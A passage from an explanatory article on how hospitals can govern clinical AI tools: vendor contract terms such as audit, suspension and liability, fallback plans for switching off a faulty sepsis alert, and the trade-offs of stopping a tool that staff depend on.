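| Earlier versions | Access to the previous version for six months | The hospital must choose between a faulty version and none |
| Audit | Tests by an examiner of the hospital's choice, especially after harm | The vendor investigates itself |
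| Suspension | The right to switch off any feature on any ward, with no fee while a fault lasts | The hospital pays for software it can't use |
| Data return | All scores and logs in a readable format, then written proof of deletion | The hospital can't investigate past harm |
| Liability | Payment for harm that the vendor's fault causes, with a cap well above the yearly fee | The hospital or its insurer pays |

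The Joint Commission and its partner recommend a right to audit vendors, but only to check that the vendors follow the agreement on patient data. A hospital that wants to audit accuracy has to ask for that separately.

The power to stop a system also needs a fallback, meaning a way to care for patients without the tool. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* advises managers of operating rooms and sterile supplies to define fallback and override procedures in advance. Hospitals already rehearse for days when the record system fails, and could use the same exercise to practise a shift without the sepsis alert. If the ward can't manage without it, the board can't in practice use its right to stop it.

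Leaving a vendor is much harder than switching off one of its features. Partners HealthCare, now Mass General Brigham, spent about $1.2 billion on its move to Epic's record system. No hospital would abandon such an investment over one bad alert, and the vendor knows it. The contract should let the hospital turn off each AI feature separately while the rest of the record system keeps running. North Country Hospital will start using Epic in spring 2027, and Batchelder and Dale expect many additional AI features to be available by then. A hospital in that position should settle these terms before it signs.

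### Switching off or carrying on

Stopping a system can also hurt patients. On the invented surgical ward, the alert was right about eight patients a month. If staff had already suspected sepsis in five of them, a six-week suspension would deprive four or five patients of a useful warning, unless the nurses' own checks caught the sepsis. Keeping the faulty version would mean 142 false alarms a month, which would take up about 24 hours of nursing time at ten minutes each. Nurses who see about 18 false alarms for every correct one will probably start to ignore them all. Switching off the alert seems right on that ward, but it would have done more harm than good on the other wards, where about one alert in five was still correct.

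Staff may also do worse without a tool than they did before it arrived. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before its introduction. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain the drop, but the result is a reason to have staff keep practising without the software.

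A hospital often has options short of shutting a system off. It can return to an earlier version, raise the threshold, limit the tool to certain patients, or let it run silently while someone investigates. The FDA's 1987 exception for urgent cases was a compromise of this kind.

The safest default when there is serious doubt about a tool depends on what care patients would get without it. If the tool only adds a warning to ordinary care, the hospital can switch it off and investigate afterwards. But if it has replaced people, switching it off may leave nobody to do the work. Before a board let software clear mammograms without a radiologist, as Mitchell Katz suggested, it would need to know who would read them if the software were switched off.
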